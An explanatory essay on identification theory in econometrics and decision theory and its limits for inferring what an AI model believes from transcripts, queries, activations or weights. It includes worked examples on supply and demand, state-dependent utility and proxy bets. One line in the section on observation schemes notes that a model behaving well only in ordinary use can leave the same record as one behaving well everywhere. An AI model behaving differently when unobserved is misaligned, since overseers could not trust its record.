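# Observational equivalence and the limits of identifying what a model believes

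## What does it mean for a belief to be identifiable?

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they imply exactly the same probabilities for everything an observer can record, so more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. This idea is part of identification theory, the study in statistics and econometrics of what one could learn from unlimited data of a given kind. Economists developed much of the theory while trying to infer the behaviour of buyers and sellers from market records. It applies equally to beliefs, which nobody observes directly. A man who carries an umbrella on clear mornings may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but want to protect an expensive suit. Watching him for ten years would show how often he takes the umbrella, but not which explanation is correct.

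AI models raise the same difficulty. A language model that answers "yes" to a question may internally represent the answer as true, or it may have learned in training that people who ask this question like to hear "yes". Identification theory lets us state exactly which explanations remain possible and which further observation or assumption would rule some of them out, but it does not determine which one is correct.

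### Hypotheses, data and equivalence classes

An *observation scheme* specifies what an observer records about an agent, such as its choices between bets or its answers to a list of questions, and under which conditions. A *hypothesis* h is a full account of how those records come about. It covers what the agent believes, what it wants and how the two lead to action, in enough detail to imply a probability distribution P(h) over everything the scheme records. Hypotheses h and h′ are observationally equivalent when P(h) = P(h′), and the *equivalence class* of h is the set of all hypotheses equivalent to it.

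An observer seldom needs the whole hypothesis. Usually the target is one feature of it, such as the probability the agent gives to rain. Write that feature as θ(h), and write H for the set of hypotheses the observer is prepared to consider. Then θ is *identified* if it takes the same value in every member of the equivalence class. If it does not, the values it takes there form the *identified set*:

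{ θ(h′) : h′ in H and P(h′) = P(h) }

Econometricians call θ point identified when this set has a single member, and partially identified when the set has several members but excludes some possible values.

The definitions of equivalence and identification are those of Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, with only the notation changed. Their hypotheses consisted of a distribution for the latent variables (those the observer does not record) and a set of relations connecting the latent variables to the recorded ones. They noted that each hypothesis generates exactly one distribution of the data, but that several hypotheses may generate the same distribution. They also warned that researchers should choose the class H from prior knowledge of the subject, and should not narrow it merely to make the quantity of interest identifiable.

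*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability using a set of possible worlds and two functions on that set. One function gives what the observer knows in each world, and the other gives what the observer wants to learn. Changing the set or either function can change whether something is identifiable, so the question "Can we tell what this agent believes?" is incomplete until we specify all three.

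### Identification and estimation

Suppose someone asks a language model the same yes-or-no question 100 times, sampling a fresh answer each time, and gets 62 yeses. The estimated probability of a yes is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.05. With 10,000 answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.005. Collecting more answers solves this problem of estimation, but it can't show whether the probability of a yes is also the model's degree of confidence in the proposition, which is a problem of identification.

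Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated identification from statistical inference by supposing that the observer already knew the whole probability distribution of the data, rather than asking what "sufficiently many" observations would show. Real samples only approach this limit. Any ambiguity that remains under this assumption is a problem of identification. A failure of identification also limits inference because, as Dufour and Hsiao (2008) note, no estimator converges on the true value of an unidentified parameter. For identified parameters such an estimator nearly always exists, though there are pathological exceptions.

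A computer will often print an estimate of something unidentified, which makes the distinction easy to miss. Franklin M. Fisher gives an example in the encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability*. A variable has a mean equal to θ₁ − θ₂, so observing it determines their difference but not either parameter. If rounding errors change the coefficients of 1 to 0.99 and 1.01 in a pair of observations, least squares returns a value for each parameter. These values are meaningless, and their variance is about 2,500 times that of the estimated difference.

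### Supply, demand and the exclusion restriction

The textbook case of failed identification is a market. A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers would offer. Write them as

demand: q = A + bp + u
supply: q = C + dp + v

where q is quantity, p is price, and u and v are latent shifts in the two curves. The observer sees only the points where the curves cross. Philip Wright noticed the trouble in 1915, in a case that Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the more than two dozen kinds of identification in econometrics, recounts with its history: what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was a supply curve, traced out as demand moved.

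Koopmans explains the failure by imagining a prankster who knows the true supply and demand equations. He adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand. If the true slopes are −3 for demand and 1 for supply, the mixed equation has a slope of −5/3. It slopes downward, as demand should, and every price and quantity that satisfies both true equations satisfies it too. Without a restriction on how the latent shifts are related, no statistical analysis can distinguish the mixed equation from the true demand equation, however many observations it uses.

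Suppose the observer also records a cost z that falls on sellers, such as a tax on the fuel that growers burn. Each unit of z raises the market price by 2 and lowers the quantity sold by 6. The tax affects buyers only through the price, so a change in z shifts the supply curve and moves the market along an unchanged demand curve. The slope of demand is therefore −6/2 = −3. In the data, this is the covariance of z with quantity divided by the covariance of z with price. A mixture of the supply and demand equations can no longer be mistaken for the demand equation, because the mixture would contain z and the demand equation does not.

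A variable used in this way is an *instrumental variable*, and the assumption that it has no direct effect on demand is an *exclusion restriction*. The instrument must also move the price, which the observer can check, and it must be unrelated to the latent shifts in demand. The supply slope is still not identified. If each unit of z directly lowers supply by e, the data imply only that −6 = 2d − e. A supply slope of 1 with a direct effect of 8 fits, and so does a slope of 2 with a direct effect of 10. To identify the supply slope, the observer can use a variable that shifts only demand, such as buyers' income. Koopmans shows that the supply slope is also identified if the latent shifts in supply and demand are independent of each other.

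The slope estimate depends on the exclusion restriction, which we cannot test with these data. Suppose the fuel tax also falls on buyers' cars and changes their demand directly by an amount g. Then −6 = 2b + g, so b = −3 − g/2. If g = −2, the slope is −2 rather than −3, but the records are identical. Koopmans and Reiersøl state that when the restrictions on an equation are only just sufficient to identify it, none of them can be tested. A second instrument would give a second estimate of the same slope. If the two estimates disagreed in unlimited data, at least one restriction would be false, but even if they agreed, both might be wrong by the same amount.

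The econometrician T. C. Liu objected around 1960 that no exclusion restriction is ever exactly true, since everything in an economy affects everything else a little. Fisher answers that small errors in the restriction produce only small errors in the result. In the example, if g lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between −3.5 and −2.5, which is still informative. But how small the errors must be depends on the strength of the instrument. If z had moved the price by 0.1 instead of 2, the same range for g would shift the slope by as much as 10 in either direction.

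The same method applies to agents. It requires a new source of variation that directly affects one part of the system and not the others. A weather forecast changes what the man with the umbrella believes about rain but not the price of his suit, so his response to it carries information about his beliefs that ten years of clear mornings did not. The exclusion restriction is that the forecast affects whether he takes the umbrella only through his beliefs about rain. It would fail if forecasts also made him worry more about his clothes.

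### Identified combinations of unidentified parts

Data sometimes determine a combination of quantities without determining any of its components. Suppose an agent values a lottery prize at a, thinks it will win with probability b, and will pay up to ab for a ticket. If it stops buying at a price of 12, an observer learns that ab = 12. The prize could be worth 20 at a probability of 0.6, or 40 at a probability of 0.3. The prize must be worth at least 12, since no probability exceeds 1, but the agent's belief is not identified because b could be any positive probability. Choices confound beliefs with values in the same way under state-dependent utility, where the value of a payoff depends on which state of the world is true.

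We can test for this kind of failure with calculus. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) proved that under weak regularity conditions a vector of parameters is locally identified exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. The information matrix measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with small changes in the parameters. If it is singular, the parameters can move in some direction without changing that distribution to first order. For an outcome equal to ab plus normal noise of variance 1, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0. The distribution stays the same to first order when a rises and b falls by the same small proportion.

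A theory that passes the local test may still have a very different alternative that fits the observations equally well. Suppose the unknowns, a and b, can be any two numbers, and the observer learns that their product is 12 and their sum is 8. No small change to the pair fits both facts, and the information matrix is nonsingular. Yet a = 2, b = 6 and a = 6, b = 2 both fit.

An observer could set a = 1 by convention and read b off the data. Lewbel calls such a restriction a free normalisation when it leaves every quantity of interest unchanged. Measuring the prize in different units is free if the observer only wants to predict which tickets the agent will buy, but not if the observer wants the probability, because the convention then determines the answer. An identified product can still be useful, depending on what the observer wants to do with it. Koopmans shows that in a market where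 the price slope of demand is unidentified, the data can still fix how much last year's income matters to demand relative to this year's.

### Learning a range

According to Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no property for most of the twentieth century. They knew that point identification often required assumptions they could hardly defend, but they saw no other way to proceed. One exception was Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 derived bounds on a regression slope for a variable measured with error. Systematic work on partial identification developed only in the 1990s, much of it by Manski himself.

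His basic example is missing data, and it applies to AI models almost unchanged. Suppose a developer asks a model a very large number of yes-or-no questions on some topic. The model answers 80 per cent of them and declines the rest, and 75 per cent of its answers are yes. The developer wants to know what share would be yes if the model answered every question. The answered questions contribute 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The declined ones could add anything from 0, if the model would have said no to all of them, to 0.2, if it would have said yes to all of them. So the identified set runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Its width equals the share of questions declined, and doubling the number of questions would not narrow it.

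Researchers usually get a single number by assuming that the missing answers resemble the observed ones, which here gives 0.75. Nothing in the records could refute that assumption, as Manski (2003) shows in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. The assumption would also be a poor one for a model trained to decline certain questions because of what the answers would contain.

Weaker assumptions can narrow a range without reducing it to a single value. In an example of Manski's, records from three clinicians, each with some outcomes missing, bound their patients' survival probability at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If all three clinicians' patients have the same chance of survival, that chance must lie in all three intervals, which overlap only between 0.5 and 0.6. The clinician's identity serves as an instrument. The third interval sets the lower limit of the final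 range even though it is the widest, and the first, which is the narrowest, has no effect on the result. The data could have refuted this assumption, because the intervals might not have overlapped.

Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He recommends starting from the range that the data and the safest assumptions allow, then showing how much each stronger assumption narrows that range. This approach suits the study of beliefs, where the assumptions are often contested. A wide range can also be enough to predict a decision. If an agent will refuse a bet at any probability below 0.5, an identified set of 0.1 to 0.3 is enough to predict that it will refuse. Similar reasoning can bound an AI's decisions in untested conditions.

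### Three senses of belief

None of this machinery works until θ has a definition, and "belief" has at least three that matter for AI models.

On the first view, a belief is a credence that explains an agent's choices. An agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain if that number, combined with what the agent values, explains the bets it makes and the precautions it takes. We attribute credences and values together, and the agent's credences are the ones in the best explanation of its conduct, whether or not anything inside the agent resembles a probability.

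A belief can also be a probability in a world model, the causal model that represents how an agent expects its actions to turn out. Two agents can assign the same probabilities to what they passively observe but have world models that differ on what an intervention would do. For example, both may think rain is very likely when they see a wet lawn, but only one may expect that hosing the lawn would bring rain.

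In the third sense, a belief is an internal state of a brain or network that is present when a proposition is true, tends to be absent when it is false, and affects what the system does. The state must both track truth and guide action, so a signal that correlated almost perfectly with whether a statement is true would not count as a belief if the rest of the network did not use it.

A system can have a belief in one of these three senses but not in another. For example, a program that copies an experienced harbour master's decisions from a long table may make choices that fit a credence of 0.7 in a storm as well as the harbour master's do, although nothing in the table tracks storms. An observer might identify the program's credence in the first sense and find no belief in the third. Evidence of belief in one sense is therefore not automatically evidence of belief in another, so a claim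 that a method recovers beliefs should specify which kind. Whether all possible evidence would settle every fact about belief is a separate philosophical question.

### What an observer of an AI model can record

Possible observation schemes for an AI model range from a few saved conversations to a complete copy of the system. Transcripts, the least informative, contain only the questions users happened to ask and the model's answers. The observer did not choose the conditions, so a model that behaves well only in ordinary use may produce the same record as one that behaves well everywhere. Even treating transcripts as samples from one distribution requires assuming that the provider did not update the model partway through. Lewbel notes that every identification argument starts from the assumption that something is already knowable, and that this assumption needs its own defence.

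An observer who can query the model can repeat a question, reword it, change one fact in a story while holding the others fixed, or offer the model a choice with different stakes. These interventions on the model's inputs provide the kind of variation that the fuel tax provided in the market. Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so the observer can read them exactly instead of estimating them from thousands of samples.

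An observer with access to a model's internals can record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. The observer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from these activations, such as whether it states something true. The observer can also overwrite activations and see how the output changes, which tests whether a signal in them affects the model's behaviour or is only correlated with it.

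Adding to the records can split equivalence classes but never merge them, because two hypotheses that predict the same joint distribution of answers and activations must also predict the same distribution of answers alone. A new record separates two hypotheses only where their predictions about it differ. In the umbrella example, recording the colour of the man's hat would not help, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about it.

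The richest evidence is the weights, the learned numbers that define the network. Anyone who has them can compute every activation and output probability for any prompt, to within the precision of the machine. This nearly eliminates the problem of estimation for any given input, but the problem of identification remains, because two hypotheses can imply the same value for every number the network computes and still differ on which of those numbers, if any, is a belief.

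## Can choices reveal beliefs when the agent's stakes are unknown?

Decision theorists have traditionally used bets to measure beliefs. If someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, we can infer that they give rain a probability of 0.30, provided that a dollar is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one. An observer who does not know the bettor's stakes in the weather cannot safely assume this, and without that assumption the ticket price is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

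### How bets became a measure of belief

Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 paper, defined subjective probability as a betting quotient, the ratio of the price an agent will pay for a ticket to the prize. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), their main theorem is that bets are coherent, meaning no combination of them guarantees a loss, if and only if the quotients obey the axioms of probability. For example, someone who pays 30 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if it rains and 80 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if it doesn't will spend $1.10 and get back only $1, whatever the weather.

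De Finetti's method works for agents who value money in proportion to its amount. Ramsey wanted to measure utility as well as belief, so he began with an "ethically neutral" event, one the agent does not care about for its own sake. If the agent is just as happy to win a prize when the event happens as when it does not, the observer gives the event a probability of one half and can then use it to measure how much the agent values other things.

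The statistician Leonard Savage generalised the approach in 1954. He started from preferences among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. On his account, an agent who would rather have a prize depend on event E than on event F regards E as more likely. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent ranks acts by their expected utility. With finitely many states this is

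Σ m(s) u(f(s))

where f(s) is what act f yields in state s, u is the agent's utility function and m is a probability distribution over the states. Savage's theorem also makes m unique, which seemed to show that a person's choices determine their beliefs.

### Aumann's letter

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a difficulty with inferring beliefs from bets in a private letter, which the economist Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Aumann's example, which *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works out in detail, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Someone who wants to know how likely he thinks she is to survive offers him bets on the outcome. But if she dies, money may mean much less to him. He might therefore bet everything on the operation succeeding, even if he expects it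 to fail, because he would enjoy the winnings only if she lived.

Savage admitted that the problem was serious but replied that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2025) quotes this reply in *Belief identification by proxy* to show that early decision theorists noticed the problem but deliberately set it aside.

Mr Smith's bets can still measure his belief even though he loves his wife. Suppose her survival adds a fixed amount to his happiness and leaves the value of each extra dollar unchanged. That amount adds equally to the expected utility of every bet, so it does not affect which bet he prefers. His bets misrepresent his belief only if her survival changes how much the payoffs are worth to him. An observer cannot tell from his choices whether it does.

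### Why the choices stay the same

Let u depend on the state, so that u_s(x) is the utility of payoff x in state s. Take an agent with belief m, and let m′ be any other distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Now define a second agent who holds belief m′ and whose utility in each state is

u′_s(x) = [m(s)/m′(s)] u_s(x)

For every act f, the second agent's expected utility is

Σ m′(s) u′_s(f(s)) = Σ m′(s) [m(s)/m′(s)] u_s(f(s)) = Σ m(s) u_s(f(s))

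The m′(s) terms cancel, so both agents assign the same expected utility to every act and choose identically from every menu. The two hypotheses are therefore observationally equivalent, even to an observer who has seen every possible choice among acts. Since m′ could be any distribution with full support, the identified set for the probability of any uncertain event is everything strictly between 0 and 1. Choices still determine which states the agent regards as possible, because the agent does not care what an act yields in a state it gives probability zero.

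Savage proved that only one probability distribution fits an agent's choices, but he considered only representations in which the same utility function applies in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that behaviour doesn't establish this restriction, since the rescaled agent also satisfies all of Savage's axioms. Ramsey's use of an ethically neutral event has the same problem. An agent's indifference between two bets can show that the products of probability and utility are equal, but the observer has to assume the event is neutral to conclude that the probabilities are equal.

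A milder form of the problem appears in experiments on language models. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a statistical model to choices that language models make under uncertainty, with separate parameters for beliefs, utilities and how consistently the language model picks the better option. The choices can determine expected utilities and consistency precisely but give little information about beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one can almost exactly offset a change in the other. The offset is only approximate, so the paper does not claim that beliefs and utilities are strictly unidentifiable, but an experimenter would still struggle to distinguish them.

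### Insurance and scoring rules

Tsakas replaces Mr Smith with a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may or may not recover within a year. She can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, for a premium of $10,000, and she is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount within each state, but an extra dollar is worth k times as much to her if he recovers. Buying the policy costs her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he does not. If p is her probability of recovery, indifference means that

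10,000 × p × k = 90,000 × (1 − p), so p = 9/(9 + k)

If money matters equally in both states, k is 1 and she gives recovery a probability of 0.90. If money matters nine times as much after a recovery, the same decision implies a probability of 0.50. An observer who could defend limits on k could narrow her probability to a range. For example, if k lies between one half and 2, her probability of recovery lies between about 0.82 and 0.95. But the observer can't get those limits from the insurance decision itself.

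Experimenters often try to elicit beliefs more directly, by paying people according to the accuracy of the probabilities they report. The most popular method is the quadratic scoring rule, which deducts a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the report and the outcome. If someone reports a probability r that the husband will recover, the penalty is proportional to (1 − r)² if he recovers and to r² if he does not. Someone who values money equally in both cases minimises the expected penalty by reporting their true belief.

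Suppose instead that the wife's true belief is 0.50 and that money is worth four times as much to her if he recovers. She will choose r to minimise

0.5 × 4 × (1 − r)² + 0.5 × 1 × r²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(1 − r) = r, so she reports 0.80. Her weighted penalty is then 0.40, compared with 0.625 if she had honestly reported 0.50. The payments therefore give her an incentive to misreport, and the experimenter records her belief as 0.80 when it is 0.50.

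Nearly all other elicitation methods have the same problem because, as Tsakas shows, they amount to a choice from a menu of acts. One common method is to find the probability x at which a person is indifferent between a prize if the event occurs and the same prize with an objective chance of x. The objective lottery can pay out in either state, so its value to the wife is proportional to x × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.5x. On the same scale, the bet on recovery is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. She is therefore indifferent at x = 0.80, which is the same wrong answer as before.

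### Does the true belief matter?

Some early theorists did not see this as a problem. They considered state-independent utility a convenient normalisation, and thought the resulting probabilities predicted choices among bets as well as any others would. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, agrees about prediction but replies that people often want to know an agent's beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks an estate agent about future house prices wants to use the forecast, and does not care whether the estate agent will buy a house.

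Baccelli gives an example in which the normalisation would cause a serious error. An outsider wants to know who will win an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, but she would find his victory so disastrous that no payment would be worth anything to her if it happened. She will therefore not bet on him at any odds. If the outsider inferred her beliefs from her bets, the outsider would conclude that the candidate had no chance.

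### Assuming that stakes do not vary

The simplest solution is to assume state-independent utility anyway. This needs no extra data, and it is reasonable when the agent has no stake in the outcome beyond the bet, such as a stranger betting on the colour of a ball. Some failures of the assumption can also be detected from choices. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success. If she lives, he values money at face value, but if she dies, he becomes cautious and values x dollars at √x. He can bet that the operation will fail, which has probability 0.5, or that it will succeed and a separate one-in-five draw will also come up, which has probability 0.1. For a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the other bet. For a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on failure. Changing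 the prize has reversed which event he seems to think more likely. That violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer who tried both prizes would know that something was wrong.

If every amount of money were worth a quarter as much to him after her death, no such reversal would occur. His choices would satisfy every axiom, and the observer would calculate a probability of success of 0.80 instead of 0.50. The observer can therefore use Savage's axioms to test whether some state-independent utility function fits the choices, but not whether the agent's own utility is state-independent.

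*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI models. The model receives a budget and, at several different sets of prices, chooses a portfolio of securities that each pay out in only one state. It passes if a single belief and a single concave utility function could explain all its choices. The test doesn't require correct answers to compare the choices with. A model that fails is not maximising expected utility with a concave, state-independent utility function. If a model passes, the rescaling still gives another belief that fits the same choices for every way its stakes might vary between states.

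### What portfolios can identify

An observer who assumes state-independent utility still needs the right kind of choices to infer beliefs. *The identification of beliefs from asset demand* (Kubler and Polemarchakis, 2015) studies an investor who divides wealth between spending now and buying assets that pay later. The observer sees how the investor's purchases respond to small changes in prices and wealth, but does not know the investor's utility function, future income or expectations about what the assets will pay.

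If the utility function u is smooth enough, the observer can identify it from how present spending responds. The observer can then recover beliefs if and only if the functions u(e_s + R_s y) for different states, together with a constant, are linearly independent. Here e_s is the investor's income in state s, R_s lists the assets' payoffs in that state, and y is the portfolio. Linear independence means that no state's utility, as a function of the portfolio, equals a weighted sum of the other states' utilities plus a constant.

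This condition can fail for familiar utility functions. An investor with logarithmic utility, no future income and a single risky asset to buy will invest the fraction β/(1 + β) of their wealth, where β is the weight they give to the future, whatever they believe about the asset. The condition also fails for an investor with utility −exp(−x) and uncertain future income who can buy only a safe asset. Their beliefs about income affect their purchases only through the expected value of exp(−income), so someone who gives equal chances to an income of 0 and an income of 1 will buy the same amount as someone certain of receiving about 0.38.

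These failures cannot occur if there is a safe asset and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Logarithmic utility has this property, so the first investor's beliefs would be identifiable if they were also offered a safe asset. Polemarchakis's earlier result, from 1983, also relied on a safe asset but did not allow for uncertain future income. All these results assume that the same utility function applies in every state, so Aumann's difficulty remains. An investor who needs money far more in a recession than in a boom could choose the same portfolio as an investor whose needs don't vary, while holding very different beliefs.

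### Asking about other circumstances

Other repairs try to measure the stakes. In 1973, Peter Fishburn proposed letting agents compare acts conditional on different events. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking what agents would choose if the states had specified probabilities. For example, an observer could tell the wife to imagine that her husband's chance of recovery is one half, then ask what sum she would value as much if he stays paralysed as she would value one dollar if he recovers. If she answers $81, then k is 81, and the insurance equation gives a probability of recovery of 9/90 = 0.10.

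The data here are hypothetical choices, since nobody can set the husband's chances to one half and watch what the wife does. The observer must assume that her tastes in the imagined case match her real ones. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must extend preferences beyond actual choices in this way. Relying on hypothetical choices weakens the original appeal of betting, which was that people back their answers with money. An observer who trusts the wife's hypothetical answers might reasonably ask her for the probability itself, though someone with a motive to hide her forecast may have none to hide what she would do with money.

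*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies decisions such as medical treatment, where the value of an outcome may depend on what would have happened otherwise. It finds that comparisons within a state are weaker evidence than comparisons across states, because they leave the subjective probability and the utility free to vary if their product stays the same. For example, asking the wife whether she prefers $10 or $20 if her husband recovers would give no information about k.

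Karni also found a method that uses real money. If the utility an agent could get in each state has an upper limit, the agent's reports approach its true beliefs as the payments grow arbitrarily large. As Tsakas notes, this requires either extremely expensive experiments or, once again, hypothetical payments.

### Agents who can influence the outcome

The rescaling argument assumes that the agent cannot affect which state occurs. Drèze showed in 1961 that beliefs may become identifiable when the agent can, a situation economists call moral hazard. Consider a boxer who believes he has a 0.6 chance of winning if he attacks and a 0.2 chance if he holds back. He will attack if he has bet on himself and hold back if he has bet on his opponent, so his choices among bets reflect both probabilities.

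To construct an alternative explanation of these choices, an observer must multiply his probability of winning by some number a and his probability of losing by some number b, and divide the utility of money in each state by the same number. If the boxer could only hold back, the new probabilities would have to satisfy

0.2a + 0.8b = 1

which has many solutions. For example, a = 3 and b = 0.5 would turn a 0.2 chance of winning into a 0.6 chance. Since he can also attack, the same a and b must satisfy

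0.6a + 0.4b = 1

The only solution to both equations is a = b = 1, so no alternative belief fits.

Baccelli proves a general version of this result. No alternative set of beliefs explains the agent's choices equally well if the agent's acts lead to at least as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. Without that independence, several distributions may not be enough. In one of his examples, an agent facing three states holds the beliefs (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) under different acts. The middle distribution is the average of the other two, so it adds no independent constraint. Multiplying the probabilities of the three states by 2, 1 and 2/3 gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which explain the agent's choices equally well.

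The result also assumes that the value of money in each state does not depend on the act. If the boxer would be ashamed of winnings he earned by holding back, a and b could differ from one bet to another and the ambiguity would return. His choices cannot rule out this possibility. In this version of the result, attacking must also take no more effort than holding back. The method cannot recover his beliefs about a fight that is already over, since he can no longer affect it.

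Baccelli notes that an agent in Drèze's model behaves exactly like a spectator who has several probability distributions in mind and judges each bet by the most favourable one. An observer therefore needs other evidence to tell whether the boxer is changing his chances or is just optimistic. The same algebra applies to pessimists, who judge each bet by the least favourable distribution, so under the same assumptions choices can identify the beliefs of some agents who don't influence anything. But those distributions may reflect how much the agent dislikes uncertainty as well as what it believes.

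### Choices under changing information

Varying an agent's information can help identify its beliefs even when its influence stays fixed. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that observers can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often an agent makes each choice under two information treatments, if one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the observer already knows how the signals work. UC Irvine's notice for an early talk on this work, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), gives Lu's two main assumptions, that the agent is Bayesian and that signals affect beliefs but not tastes.

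UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* applies the idea to a manager who hires few applicants from a minority group. The manager may think they are less qualified, or may be prejudiced and willing to give something up to avoid working with them. If the company introduces a test of ability, the manager's decisions should follow the applicants' actual quality more closely, while any prejudice stays the same. The change in hiring therefore contains information about the manager's beliefs that the original hiring rate did not.

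This simplified example shows the calculation when the signal is known. Suppose qualified applicants pass the test 90 per cent of the time and unqualified ones 30 per cent of the time, and the manager hires everyone who passes and nobody who fails. If the hiring rate is 48 per cent, the proportion q of qualified applicants satisfies 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.48, so q = 0.30. An applicant who passes then has about a 0.56 probability of being qualified, and one who fails about 0.06. The manager's threshold for hiring must lie between these figures, and more varied choices would narrow the range.

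To treat 0.30 as the manager's own belief, the observer must also assume that applicants pass the test as often as the manager expects. This assumption fails if the manager is mistaken about the group. The manager's tastes may also change, since seeing good test results could make the manager less prejudiced. The method also needs many similar decisions with independent signals, which exist for hiring, loans and medical advice but not for one man's recovery or the next presidential election.

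People also decide how much information to gather. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) examines agents for whom attention is costly. In its benchmark case, where agents have no unobserved differences, an observer who has identified the utilities and the cost of attention can then identify an agent's prior belief from its choices, even if that belief is mistaken. But if the observer does not know the prior, the choices identify only certain features of one component of utility, so the observer may not know enough to infer the prior.

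### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas proposes a method that needs very little data and works for single events. The observer has the wife bet on a related fact instead of on her husband's recovery. She must have no reason to care about this fact once she knows whether he has recovered. Tsakas calls the fact a proxy and compares its role to that of an instrumental variable.

In his main example, the husband is taking part in a trial of a promising drug. He has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise receives a placebo, and his wife does not know which. The proxy is the group he is in. It must meet four conditions:

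- P0: once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she has no stake in which group he was in.
- P1: some event involving the proxy leaves her original belief about recovery unchanged. Here, that event is his receiving the placebo.
- P2: her probability for each group agrees with a publicly known one, in this case 50 per cent.
- P3: her beliefs about the proxy, conditional on each state, are linearly independent. With two states, this just means that she thinks the drug affects his chances.

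The experimenter asks her how likely it is that her husband received the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. A scoring rule determines her payment for each answer, but she receives only the payment for the answer whose condition comes true. Within each question his health is fixed, so an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether he received the drug or the placebo. That value multiplies every possible payment by the same amount, so it does not affect her best answer.

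Suppose she answers 0.80 and 0.40. Her overall probability that he received the drug must be an average of these two numbers, weighted by her probabilities for recovery and paralysis. Since she knows that the overall probability is 0.50, her probability of recovery w satisfies

0.80w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.50

and so w = 0.25. Multiplying through gives her joint beliefs:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
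|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The 0.25 figure includes the drug's possible benefit. To find out what she believed before the trial, the observer looks only at the placebo row, where her probability of recovery is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10.

If this is the same woman who was indifferent about the insurance, we would have inferred a belief of 0.90 by assuming state-independent utility. Combining the true figure of 0.10 with the insurance equation shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers as if he doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, but an experimenter who obtained such a large ratio would have good reason to recheck the four conditions.

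If P0 fails, the answer can change considerably. Suppose patients who recover on the drug must keep paying for it, so that if the husband recovers, money is worth twice as much to his wife if he was in the drug group as it is if he wasn't. The scoring rule then leads her to double the odds she reports that he was in the drug group, given that he recovered. Her report of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, would come from a true belief of 2 to 1, or about 0.67. Repeating the calculation with that figure gives w = 0.375 and an original belief in recovery of 0.25 instead of 0.10. P1 could fail too, if the husband knows about the trial and even a placebo improves his chances.

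When a proxy seems doubtful, the experimenter can look for another. One of Tsakas's alternatives is a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is correlated with recovery. Learning of this correlation does not change the husband's treatment, so the wife's overall probability that he will recover is already the belief the experimenter wants. With the same answers as before, that probability would be 0.25.

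An experimenter can also construct a proxy. Tsakas suggests collecting predictions from several doctors and putting a green ball in an urn for each one who expects recovery and a red ball for each one who does not. The experimenter then adds some meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. If it is green, the experimenter tells the wife so, and also tells her what fraction of the green balls represent real predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball represents a real prediction or is meaningless. The wife only has to think that the doctors' predictions contain some information, not that they are accurate. The same approach could measure the beliefs of a financial analyst with undisclosed investments, or help establish whether partisan voters really expect their own candidate to win.

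The wife must reason well about conditional probabilities, because the calculation assumes she uses Bayes' rule. Many people find it hard to work backwards from a recovery to the chance that a patient received the drug. Tsakas suggests correcting for known errors in how people update, which requires separate data about those errors.

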